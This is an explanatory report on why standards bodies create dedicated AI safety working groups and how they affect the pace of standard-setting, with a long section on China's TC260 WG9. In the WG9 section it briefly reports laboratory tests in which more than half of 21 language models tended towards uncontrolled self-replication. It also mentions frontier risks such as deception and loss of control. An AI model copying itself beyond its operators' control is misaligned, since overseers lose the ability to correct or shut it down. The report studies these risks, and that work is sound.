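# Dedicated AI safety working groups in standards bodies: why they are created and how they affect the pace of standard-setting

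## What a safety working group is and where AI has them

Technical standards set shared terms, test methods or requirements for a product or process. Companies design products to meet them, auditors check against them, and regulators use them to decide whether a product is acceptable. Standards bodies develop and publish them through an agreed procedure. These bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the European telecommunications institute ETSI, the engineers' association IEEE, the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, and the American body ASTM International.

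In a standards body, small groups of experts called working groups write most of the text. A dedicated safety working group is one whose stated scope is the safety or security of a technology. Several bodies have such a group for artificial intelligence. The newest is Working Group 9 (WG9), which TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, created in March 2026. A working group writes a standard but does not approve it, so to judge whether a separate group speeds up standard-setting, one must first know who makes each decision and how long each step takes.

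### Who drafts and who votes

ISO and IEC run their technical work under common rules, the *Directives, Part 1*. The edition that ISO/IEC (2026) published in July took effect on 5 October. The members of both organisations are national bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States. A technical management board can create a technical committee for a subject only if two-thirds of the national bodies voting agree and at least five of those in favour intend to take an active part. A technical committee can in turn create subcommittees, also by a two-thirds vote. The subcommittee for AI is SC 42, part of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. Each country has one vote in SC 42.

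In each committee, a national body chooses to be either a participating member (P-member), which must vote, or an observer, which receives the documents and may comment. Outside organisations can join as liaisons, without a vote. ISO lists IEEE, ITU, ETSI and the industry consortium MLCommons among SC 42's "category A" liaisons, which may propose new projects and send experts to working groups.

A committee sets up a working group for specific projects. P-members and liaison organisations appoint its experts, but those from P-members speak for themselves, not for their countries. The group works by consensus and sends its draft to the committee. The committee appoints a convenor to run the meetings for terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms. Six months after a group finishes its last project, the central office disbands it unless the committee can justify keeping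 it.

When more than one committee has an interest in a project, they can form a joint working group. If one committee belongs to ISO and the other to IEC, each organisation holds its own ballots on the same text. Such a group brings together two communities of experts, but its text must pass twice as many votes.

Committees also use advisory groups, which can recommend new work but cannot write standards, and ad hoc groups, which study one defined problem and then dissolve. SC 42 had three study groups in its early period, and the officer lists of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) show that all three convenors also led working groups. The term means something different at ITU, where a "study group" is a standing body responsible for a subject, much like a technical committee at ISO.

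### From proposal to publication

A national body that wants an international standard on how to shut down an AI system safely can first ask SC 42 for a preliminary work item, which allows up to 24 months of study. It then submits a formal proposal. P-members have 12 weeks to vote on it, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of the approving countries must also commit experts. The project enters the work programme, and its development time starts to count, only after this approval.

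The working group now revises a working draft until its experts agree on it. The committee then circulates the result as a committee draft, normally for eight weeks and sometimes in several rounds, and has to answer every comment. The committee's chair decides when there is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. An objector has a right to a hearing but no veto. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter. The chair may also skip the committee draft once the experts confirm that they agree. Although neither the chair nor the convenor can outvote anyone, a project's speed depends a good deal on their judgement.

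All national bodies may vote at the enquiry stage, including those that never joined the committee. The vote lasts 12 weeks. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. The quarter rule is often harder to meet. If 30 P-members vote and nobody else does, eight negative votes defeat the draft even though the other 22, or 73%, approved it.

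A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the group revises it, and national bodies vote on a final draft for six more weeks. The same thresholds apply, and no further technical changes are allowed. The central office then publishes the standard within six weeks. Other bodies differ in the details, but the UK's AI Standards Hub divides the procedures of ISO, ITU, IEEE and the British national body into the same six broad stages.

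Until October 2026, ISO projects ran on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO (2026) announced in a letter of 1 May that the tracks would end, but the list of new proposals that ISO (2026) circulated for July still used all three: 18 months for a method of assessing nature-related issues, 24 for human resource metrics and 36 for a model of IT governance. Every project now has 36 months to reach the approval stage, and a full standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The central office cancels projects that miss the limit. The pace of SC 42 projects that finished before the change can only be judged fairly against the track they were on.

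The 36-month limit allows roughly 156 weeks. With a single committee draft, the comment period and the enquiry vote take 20 weeks, and secretariats may use up to 36 more to compile comments and prepare texts. That leaves about 100 weeks for drafting and for arguing over comments, most of which happens in the working group. A well-run group could save time there, but it cannot shorten the votes. Pace is usually measured here from a project's approval to its publication, which leaves out the optional two years of preliminary study. A project can therefore look quick because most of the thinking was done before approval.

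### Reports, specifications and standards

Committees can publish documents that are easier to approve than a full standard. A technical report contains only information, without requirements or recommendations, and needs a simple majority of the P-members voting in one eight-week ballot. A technical specification can contain requirements and suits a subject that is still developing. It needs two-thirds of the P-members voting but skips the enquiry stage, and competing specifications on the same subject can coexist. A publicly available specification serves an urgent market need, passes by simple majority and lasts at most six years. An international standard must go through the full procedure. Because a report needs much less agreement than a standard, a group that publishes a report in 18 months has not outpaced one that publishes a standard in 36.

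All of these documents are voluntary when they appear. They become binding when somebody with authority over a company adopts them:

- Through law. A legislator or regulator can require compliance with a named standard. In China a mandatory national standard (GB) binds by law, while a recommended one (GB/T) does not by itself. The European Union uses a softer form, the harmonised standard: a company that follows it enjoys a presumption that it complies with the law, but may prove compliance in another way.
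- Through contracts. A buyer writes the number of the standard into the contract, and a supplier that departs from it is then in breach.
- Through purchasing. A public agency or a large company accepts bids only from suppliers that hold a certificate.

ISO and IEC note that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards special status. Governments must generally base their technical regulations on a relevant international standard, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. National bodies may also republish ISO and IEC documents as their own national standards.

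### Safety, security and *anquan*

AI safety means preventing harm that AI systems cause, and AI security means protecting AI systems from attack. In an article for ASTM International, Hunt (2026) reports an example from Travis Norton, who chairs ASTM's subcommittee on connected products, in which a delivery robot fails to recognise a person and runs into them. That is a safety failure. If an intruder had tampered with the robot's software so that it ignored pedestrians, a security failure would have caused the same injury. For this reason, Norton's subcommittee works on both safety and security, and its guide on connected consumer products covers cybersecurity weaknesses because they can make a product dangerous.

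Functional safety is narrower than either. It is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system, such as an emergency stop, working correctly.

English-speaking committees often assign safety and security to different groups. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, so translators have to choose between them. A Chinese group with *anquan* in its name may work on harmful outputs, attacks against models, or both, and readers can tell which only from its list of tasks.

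### What counts as a dedicated group

Since October 2026, ISO has required every project to belong to a working group, with a transition until April 2027 for projects already under way. The fact that a safety document has a working group is therefore weak evidence that anyone gave safety special treatment. The relevant test is whether the group's own scope is safety or security.

A single safety project inside a general group does not count as a safety working group. SC 42's first project on functional safety began this way in April 2020, under WG 3, its working group on trustworthiness. JWG 4, the joint ISO and IEC group on functional safety and AI, came later. WG 3 itself does not count either, because it also handles robustness, bias, transparency and other qualities, so its safety projects compete with the rest for the same experts and meeting time. Government AI safety institutes, such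 as Britain's AI Security Institute, are also different. They test models and publish research under the authority of a government. They can send experts to a standards body, but they do not need the agreement of competing companies or countries before they publish.

IEEE has several safety projects under its general Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, which covers everything from model interfaces to power-line monitoring. IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* page lists risk and trustworthiness as one need among many. In October 2026, IEEE Computer Society's *Active PARs*, the list of approved projects, still listed P3396 as in drafting. P3396 is a recommended practice for defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility. P3395, on safeguards and controls for AI models, was also in drafting. P3462, on protecting children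 from sexual abuse involving generative models, had already reached the September agenda of the committee that reviews finished IEEE standards. All three projects are under the same committee, so the type of committee cannot explain the difference in progress. P3462's narrower subject might explain it, but three projects are too few to tell.

ITU launched its Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI in July 2026. *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (Davison, 2026) describes the group's concern as AI agents, which act on a person's behalf and might impersonate people or act without authorisation. The group's tasks include common terms, reference architectures, security criteria and benchmarks for the continuous assessment of agents, and a roadmap for later standards. Debora Comparin and Amir Banifatemi co-chair the group, which is open to all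 interested experts and reports to Study Group 17, ITU's security standards group. Its first two meetings were scheduled for Paris in November 2026 and Geneva in January 2027. Its subject makes it a dedicated safety group, or close to one, but its work is preparatory, and it is up to Study Group 17 to turn the results into ITU standards.

Stakeholders voted without dissent in March 2026 to create an ASTM committee on AI in manufacturing systems, and by the end of April ASTM International (2026) had announced that its board had approved it as Committee F50. The committee held its founding meeting in Dallas in June. ASTM International's *Committee F50 on Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing Systems* page lists 55 members and no standards so far. According to CESMII's *Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing Systems*, a workshop page from the American smart manufacturing institute, F50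 has since formed an executive subcommittee and four working ones, for terminology, data, critical requirements and planning. None is for safety. ASTM International's *Committee F50 Scope* lists nine areas, one of which covers safety together with data security and cybersecurity. ASTM does much of its AI safety work outside F50, product by product. For example, its pool safety subcommittee has published a specification for camera systems that detect drowning.

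The table lists the dedicated groups for AI in late 2026, together with the general committees and projects that are easiest to confuse with them.

| Body | Group or project | Dedicated to safety or security? |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 (China) | WG9, created March 2026 | Yes |
| ISO and IEC | JWG 4, functional safety and AI | Yes, for functional safety |
| ETSI | Committee on securing AI | Yes, for security; a whole committee |
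| MLCommons | AI safety working group | Yes, in a consortium |
| ITU | Focus group on trust and identity | Largely; preparatory work only |
| CEN and CENELEC (Europe) | JTC 21, serving the EU's AI Act | No, a general AI committee |
| IEEE | P3396, still in drafting | No, one project in a general committee |
| ASTM International | Committee F50, founded June 2026 | No, a committee for one industry |

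## Why bodies create separate groups, and what makes committees slow

A standards body that sets up a separate safety group usually gives a reason in the group's mandate, but it may have others. Five reasons are plausible, and each would leave different evidence in minutes, membership lists, dates and published documents.

### Five possible reasons

The simplest reason to create a separate safety group is to relieve an overloaded general group. If overload was the problem, minutes from before the split should show that the group postponed safety items or that approved projects waited months for a first draft. After the split, both the safety projects and the general group's remaining projects should move faster. But the split adds no capacity if the same people attend both groups' meetings.

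A body may also create a separate group to attract experts who would not join the general one. An engineer who certifies emergency stops has little reason to attend a week of discussion on AI vocabulary and bias. The best evidence of this motive is the membership list, which should include many experts who are new to the committee and come from another profession or from a committee that already works on safety.

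A standards body may create a separate group because a regulator has asked for standards. If so, the request should predate the group, and the group's mandate should cite the law, repeat its deadline and use its terms. A group formed years before the law had some other origin, even if it later serves the law. A regulator's demand also makes it harder to compare the pace of separate and general groups, because a legal deadline could speed up either kind.

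Standards bodies also compete for subjects. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), a survey of how industries settle on common designs, describes a model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which companies take their technology to the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users. A body without an AI safety group may therefore lose the subject to one that has such a group. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief on where governments should pursue AI safety standards, describes ITU as trying to strengthen its position in AI through focus groups and an annual summit. Signs that a body created a group to compete would be a proposal that names a competing body, a founding date soon after a rival group's, and a scope much wider than the first projects need.

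Finally, a body may want to show concern without changing much. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many formal structures reflect what society expects organisations to have. Adopting these structures brings an organisation legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival, and it can keep them "decoupled" from its daily work. A safety group of this kind would appear in press releases and on the organisation chart while other groups kept writing the important documents. It would meet rarely, start few projects or restate older documents, and have no effect on other groups' drafts. Any new group looks much like this in its first year, so it would be unfair to call one ceremonial before it has had the three years that ISO allows for a normal project.

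A body can have several of these reasons at once, but they imply different effects on pace. A group that relieves overload or adds expertise should shorten the time from approval to publication. A body competing with rivals has a reason to start many projects quickly, but not necessarily to finish them. A ceremonial group should affect neither project starts nor the time to publication.

### Delay as a war of attrition

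Committees lose time to fixed voting periods, administration and technical difficulty. Some have reduced these delays. The IEC's annual reports gave an average of 87 months per standard in 1991, and by 1999 the organisation was completing a fifth of its standards in under three years. Economists have mostly studied the delay that arises when members want different outcomes.

Economists often describe negotiation in standards committees as a war of attrition, a contest that lasts until one side gives up. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares committees with markets, where one company adopts its own design and hopes that others follow. In its model, a committee is more likely to arrive at a common standard but takes longer. *A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards* (Delaney and Driouchi, 2024) questions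 whether the two can be ranked in general. It finds that when payoffs are uncertain, a firm should negotiate as long as it would gain nothing by moving first, and otherwise adopt its own design at once.

Suppose two firms in a working group each want the group to adopt their own test method. A firm gains *a* if its method is adopted and a smaller amount, *b*, if the other firm's is. Neither gains anything until they agree. They cannot pay each other or combine the methods, so the dispute ends only when one gives way. Both discount future gains at a rate *r* per year.

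Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, a set of lecture notes, derives how long this takes by comparing the cost and benefit of holding out a little longer. A firm could have *b* today by giving way, so each year of waiting costs it the interest on that sum, *rb*. In return it has some chance that the other firm gives way first, which would bring it an extra *a* − *b*. If the chance were high, the firm would certainly wait, and if it were low, the firm would give up immediately. A drawn-out dispute is possible only if the two sides balance exactly:

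*rb* = (rate at which the other firm gives way) × (*a* − *b*)

Each firm therefore gives way at a rate of *rb*/(*a* − *b*) per year. The dispute ends as soon as either does so, which doubles the rate, and the average wait is one divided by the combined rate:

expected delay = (*a* − *b*)/(2*rb*)

Suppose *r* = 0.1, winning is worth *a* = 10 to each firm and losing is worth *b* = 8. Waiting costs each firm 0.8 a year and the extra prize for winning is 2, so each gives way at a rate of 0.4 a year. The combined rate is 0.8, and the expected delay is 1.25 years. If *b* is only 5, waiting costs 0.5 a year, the extra prize is 5 and each firm gives way at a rate of 0.1, so the expected delay is 5 years. The delay quadruples because losing is worse, even though winning is worth the same. These numbers are illustrative and not drawn from a real committee.

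On average, the delay also wastes everything the firms are fighting over. Since each firm is indifferent between waiting and giving way at once, its expected payoff is only *b*, the amount it would get by giving way on the first day. In the second example that is 5 each, whereas a coin toss at the start would have given them an average of 7.5. More impatient firms settle sooner but are no better off. With *r* = 0.2, the expected delay falls to 2.5 years, but each firm's expected payoff is still 5.

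A coin toss makes sense only if the proposals are equally good. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009, published in a journal in 2012), Farrell and Simcoe assumed instead that only each firm knows the quality of its own proposal. The firm with the better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer and wins. Delay therefore helps select the better proposal, but it grows in proportion to what they call vested interest, which is the winner's advantage divided by the loser's gain, or (*a* − *b*)/*b*. This is 0.25 and 1 in the two examples. As vested interest approaches zero, the group picks the better proposal with almost no delay.

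The simple model should not be taken too literally. Levin points out that it has other solutions, in which one firm gives way immediately because it expects the other never to. In the drawn-out solution, if the firms are unequal, the one that values winning more gives way faster, which is odd. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2022) found that the drawn-out solution disappears if the firms' running payoffs fluctuate at random and they would receive different amounts on leaving. In Farrell and Simcoe's version, a firm's private knowledge of its proposal determines how long it waits, so the model does not depend on random timing. Real committees can also compromise, for example by leaving options in the text for each company. The model fits best where a group has to choose, such as between two incompatible tests for the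 same hazard.

### Choosing members and a chair

Taking part in standards work is expensive, so the firms with the most to gain are the most likely to send people. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate of $50,000 a year, per standards body, for a medium to large company that uses standards. A safety group that recruits by open invitation may therefore have more vested interest than the industry as a whole. To counter this, a standards body could pay for members who care little which proposal wins, such as academics or consumer groups. It could also reduce the advantage of winning, for instance by limiting what patent holders may charge.

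In their 2011 survey, Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a standards body may work faster if it places competing interests in separate working groups. This is the most direct argument in this literature for splitting a committee. It depends on separating firms that would otherwise block each other, not on expertise, so a new safety group with the same rivals in it would gain no speed this way. Splitting also works well only if users want variety and can easily convert between the resulting standards. Two groups with different definitions of a dangerous AI capability would probably pass their dispute up to the parent committee.

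Economists developed these models for compatibility standards, where even the losing company gains because its products will work with everyone else's. A company may see no such gain in a safety requirement that adds to its costs. In the simple model, the expected delay grows without limit as *b* approaches zero. A company that would rather have no standard at all has no reason to give way.

A regulator can shorten the delay. Suppose any agreed standard would give each firm legal certainty worth another 5, so that *a* = 10 and *b* = 5 become 15 and 10. The firms disagree as much as before, but the expected delay falls from 5 years to 2.5. A regulator's demand may therefore speed up a group more than its separate status does.

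A neutral chair can also help, given enough authority. Farrell and Simcoe imagine a neutral participant who can end the contest but does not know which proposal is better. This participant should let the firms argue for a while, so that weak proposals drop out, and then choose at random among those that remain. The choice should come sooner when the vested interest is greater. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and *r* is again 0.1, their formulas put the choice at about 18 months for a vested interest of 0.25 and about 14 months for a vested interest of 1. One firm will already have given way by then in 89% of disputes in the first case and 56% in the second.

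Convenors in ISO and IEC cannot choose between competing proposals by tossing a coin. The nearest equivalent is for a convenor or chair to judge that the members have reached consensus. Members will accept that judgement more readily from someone whose employer has no proposal in the contest. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that neutral members with the deciding votes could also settle the contest, as could a government agency that will make the choice itself if the industry has not agreed by a certain date.

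A deadline of that kind works because it leads to a decision, whereas ISO's 36-month limit leads only to the project's cancellation. If the firms can propose the project again, they have less reason to compromise before the limit is reached.

### Commercial conflict in internet standards

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) provides the best evidence that conflict slows committees. It studies the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on. The IETF began among academic and government researchers, but as the internet became commercial, the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% in 2001.

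Simcoe collected the 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once, which came from 249 groups. A new standard took an average of 774 days from first submission to last revision. This measure differs slightly from the time between a project's approval and publication.

Simcoe measured commercial conflict by the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations in the year before the group received the draft. The idea is that more companies join when a technology is close to market, and they then have products to protect.

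A commercially important standard might also take longer because it is more complicated or because its working group is busy. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that the same groups publish. These documents go through the same procedure, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe measured how much delays rose with the commercial share for each kind of document and attributed the difference to conflict. The main comparison covered 773 standards and 393 other documents.

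Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard. Over the period, participation rose by about 30 points, which amounts to nearly eight months. The estimate varied with the method:

- It fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group.
- It fell to 4.2 days in an analysis of standards alone, without the comparison documents.
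- It rose to 12.3 days after a correction for authors who might have moved contested drafts off the standards track.

The effect was largest for standards close to the user, such as those for applications, where companies were introducing the most new products. In some other areas it was close to zero.

Simcoe also found that having academic or non-profit authors added about five months to the time a standard took, again relative to the comparison documents. This is probably because such authors have little to trade, whereas a large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another. Within single working groups, the effect was smaller, about three months, and no longer statistically significant. It still complicates the advice to recruit neutral members, because drafts with outsiders among the authors were slower even though groups with more outsiders on the mailing list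 were faster. A safety group might do better to use academics as reviewers or convenors than to have them write a contested text.

The study has several weaknesses. Drafts were not randomly assigned to the standards track, and the mailing-list share is only an indirect measure of conflict. A second measure, based on companies' patents, showed no clear effect in the main comparison. The main analysis leaves out the drafts that never became published documents, about 40% of the total, although a separate model that included them also found that commercial participation slowed standards more than other documents. Simcoe also did not compare specialised groups with general ones, so although the results support the idea that conflict causes delay, they do not show whether a separate safety group would reduce it.

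### When a faster standard is a worse one

Some delay is useful. In Simcoe's model, proposals improve while the committee talks, so even members with no private interests would wait for a good one. Earlier versions of the study also found that standards that took longer were cited more, while the comparison documents showed no such pattern. This may mean that debate improves standards, or only that people debate and cite important standards more.

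Setting a standard quickly is riskier when nobody yet knows what a good one would contain. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness and bias in large language models as their case. The experts valued the formal bodies' reputation, procedures and broad representation, but also described trouble with adoption, participation, questions of value and the speed of technical change. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should standardise well-established "trailing-edge" issues and develop partner organisations, or regulatory intermediaries, for "leading-edge" technical questions.

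If they are right, a dedicated group could work quickly and still do harm. A test for dangerous capabilities might enter contracts and regulations just before researchers discover that models can pass it without being safe. Companies that had spent money on the test would then resist changing it. This argument is convincing for subjects where the science is unsettled, but it applies much less to functional safety, where engineers have decades of experience with control systems. Fairness is also an unusually hard case, because people disagree about the aim as well as the method.

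Waiting also has drawbacks. Farrell and Simcoe note in their survey that bodies can avoid deadlock by starting before companies commit to rival designs. But companies see little profit in contributing at that stage, so the work depends on universities and government laboratories. Because agreement is easiest when the least is known, a technical report or specification is a reasonable compromise. It lets a group publish early without presenting its text as settled. Later revision is only a limited remedy, because committees can revise a standard whenever they choose but typically do so every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*.

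More standards do not necessarily make the rules clearer. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and describes companies that no longer know which ones to follow or whom to hire to check compliance. Its five-phase plan for standards bodies puts faster development second, after work to make existing efforts coherent, with certification and assurance third and broader participation last. That order is open to question, because a body that speeds up before it broadens participation may have to defend its standards to people who had no part in writing them.

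*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* deals with this conflict directly. It judges possible forums for AI safety standards by three criteria. Responsiveness is the ability to keep up with AI and revise standards in time. Legitimacy requires a broad range of interests to take part and the relevant countries to endorse the result. Expertise is the technical knowledge needed to write requirements that people can apply and check. The brief rates three groupings of countries:

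| Forum | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, including the US, UK and EU | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| A globally inclusive forum with the membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low |

These ratings are judgements, and the low one for expertise is the most doubtful, because a committee with wide membership can still recruit specialists for a particular group. The trade-off between responsiveness and legitimacy is more plausible. Each additional country or company brings another set of interests to satisfy. Leaving some out saves time at first, but that advantage ends when their support is needed.

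The brief would therefore assign safety thresholds for advanced models to the like-minded signatories, incident response plans to a forum that includes China, and shared methods of interpreting models to the global forum. The last choice fits Roberts and Ziosi's argument better than it seems to. The US standards agency NIST lists interpretability among the subjects that need more basic research, so handling it in a slow forum would do little harm. Thresholds are harder to place because they depend on how much risk a society will accept, and a small group can agree on that quickly without persuading anyone outside it.

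A dedicated group inside ISO and IEC lets a few specialists draft quickly while every national body keeps its vote. But those that took no part in the drafting might not object until the enquiry stage, when they can still defeat the text.

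## China's AI safety working group in the national cybersecurity committee

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, worked on AI safety for more than six years without a dedicated working group. On 20 March 2026 it announced one, Working Group 9 (WG9), and invited organisations to join.

The committee writes national standards on cybersecurity and data security. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards work, reports more than 400 published standards and over 80 in development as of April. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the secretariat. The chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. WG9, the AI safety working group, therefore works much closer to a regulator than a group in ISO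 or IEC does.

### AI safety in TC260 before 2026

AI safety entered TC260 as a branch of data security. In 2019 the special working group on big data security started a white paper on the subject, and the committee, then abbreviated NISSTC in English, released it that December. NISSTC's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition* (2019) deals mainly with the security of AI itself and, according to SESEC (2020), proposes a framework for a future system of AI security standards. Twenty-nine companies and institutions compiled it, including Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba.

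When TC260 met in Wuhan in November 2023, six working groups discussed AI security standards, including those on cryptography and big data, according to SESEC. Before WG9 was created, the Special Working Group for Emerging Technology Security (SWG-ETS) handled most of the work. That group also covered subjects such as quantum computing, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI.

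Under this arrangement, TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025), the framework was meant to put into practice the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government had released in October 2023. SESEC summarizes the framework's contents as governance principles, safety risks, technical measures and safety guidelines. The AI Safety Standards System, a plan for the standards that would implement the framework, followed in January 2025. The first national standards on AI security reached their final versions later that year.

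In September 2025, TC260 and CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, released version 2.0 of the framework under the CAC's guidance. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. The framework is not binding, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that it could preview later technical standards and perhaps regulations.

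### Tasks, leaders and members

According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership*, the call for members tasks WG9 with studying the state of AI security standards and their trends, proposing a system of such standards, and writing the standards. This scope names no law, deadline or particular hazard. English sources translate the *anquan* in the group's name as either "safety" or "security", and its projects cover both.

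The 2019 white paper and the January 2025 plan had already outlined systems of standards. When WG9 began work, TC260 had not yet updated the 2025 plan to match version 2.0 of the framework. AI Safety in China expected a revised plan to be an early sign of what WG9 intended to do. However, TC260 moved on to version 3.0 in September 2026, so a plan based on version 2.0 would have been out of date within months.

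Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs WG9. It has four vice-chairs:

- Zhang Zhen, from CNCERT, which is under the CAC.
- Wei Kai, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). This think tank belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).
- Sheng Xiaobao, from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security.
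- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

The leadership includes institutions linked to the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the police. None of the five leaders represents a company that sells AI.

Companies, universities, research institutes and other legal entities registered in China can apply to join WG9 if they work in the field, so foreign companies can take part through their Chinese subsidiaries. By April WG9 had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. Concordia AI, which covers WG9 in its newsletter, is also a member.

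WG9's members have greater formal influence than the experts in an ISO working group. WG9's members join as organisations, and in July they voted on whether to release drafts for public comment. In ISO and IEC, the parent committee makes that decision.

Other TC260 groups kept some of the committee's AI work after WG9 was formed. In the week of WG9's first meeting, the data security group, WG8, considered one proposal on how AI agents process data and another on protecting the personal information of AI users. SWG-ETS also continued to meet. A company that makes AI agents now has to follow at least two groups, which may need to reconcile their texts.

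### The first projects and the search for frontier risks

WG9 first met on 31 March 2026 in Zhuhai, during TC260's Standards Week. SESEC's report counts eight proposals for new projects, five standards under development and two translations of standards into foreign languages. The agenda that SESEC published names only six of the proposals:

| Stage in March 2026 | Subjects |
|---|---|
| New proposals | Government use of large models; human-like interactive services; agent security; code generation services; secure training corpora; detection of AI-generated content |
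| Drafts | Agent applications; code generation services |
| Drafts for public comment | Maturity of an organisation's AI security; classification and grading of AI applications; applications involving minors |

None of these titles refers to a frontier risk, a danger specific to the most capable models, such as deception, loss of human control or help with making biological weapons. This is surprising given who chairs the group. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a strategy for managing such risks and the results of its own tests in 2025. The laboratory's researchers also put 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in workload. More than half tended towards uncontrolled self-replication, AI Safety in China reported.

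At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for more international cooperation, such as countries recognising each other's test results. CAICT, which supplies a vice-chair, had already added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February.

TC260's earlier documents contained little about these risks. Its first national standards on AI security focused on current harms, as AI Safety in China noted when the final versions appeared. The committee's September 2025 guide to AI emergencies sorts incidents into four levels of severity and covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, but does not mention loss of control. Plans for technical standards did include frontier risks, as AI Safety in China (2025) reported in April 2025, but the standards themselves did not yet cover them.

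WG9's proposed requirements for agent applications include human intervention in high-risk operations and an emergency shutdown. In spring 2026, TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats and recommends eight new standards. Most of the report concerns immediate problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. But it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

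The March list is a poor test of the chair's influence, because WG9 was only 11 days old and three of its drafts were already at the public comment stage. Projects that start in 2027 will be a better test. There is also a reasonable argument for leaving frontier risks out for now, since Roberts and Ziosi advise formal bodies against standardising leading-edge questions themselves. A research laboratory could develop and revise tests for loss of control for several years before WG9 turned any of them into a standard.

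If frontier risks do enter the list, the project could as easily have come from the CAC's leadership as from Zhou. The CAC's deputy director is in charge of TC260, and according to a September 2026 headline in AI Safety in China, China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks.

Zhou's position could also create a conflict of interest. His laboratory has released AgentDoG, a set of models that monitor AI agents for unsafe behaviour, along with a benchmark of 500 agent interactions. TC260's priorities for 2026 include "AI safety guardrails", a category that includes AgentDoG. If WG9 has to choose a test method for guardrails, one of the candidates may come from Zhou's laboratory. The conflict would be milder than if he worked for a company, since the laboratory has state backing and gives these models away, but he would still not be the neutral chair Farrell and Simcoe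 have in mind.

### Two mandatory standards

Two projects at the first meeting were for mandatory national standards, one on AI services that imitate a human companion and the other on AI agents. Both came from the CAC's agenda.

The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025 and planned a mandatory standard alongside them. The proposal that came to WG9 sets basic and enhanced requirements for data security, content safety and risk management. Members debated how to prevent harm and over-reliance on AI, protect children, and let users delete what a service has stored about them. They also debated whether the classification was detailed enough.

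On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules, which settled several points outside WG9:

- They apply only to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, which excludes educational tutoring bots and productivity assistants.
- Providers no longer need a person to take over the conversation when, for example, a user expresses suicidal thoughts. They must instead take necessary steps to help and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
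- Providers must offer separate modes for different age groups and obtain parental consent for users under 14. They may not offer minors virtual partners or family members.

A regulator with the power to decide can end an argument early in this way, but its decision can also create work. SESEC expected WG9 to revise the draft standard significantly to match the rules. WG9's leaders expect the standard to be approved for publication in April 2027. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, so providers will have to comply for about nine months before they know the final technical requirements.

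The CAC also proposed the standard on agent applications, and China Mobile, the state-owned telecommunications company, led the drafting. As presented in April, the standard covered agents that can use system tools to carry out a user's wishes, whether they run on phones, computers or wearable devices, or in the cloud. It contained requirements for identifying agents, granting them permissions, keeping logs and blocking abnormal behaviour, from design to maintenance. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties.

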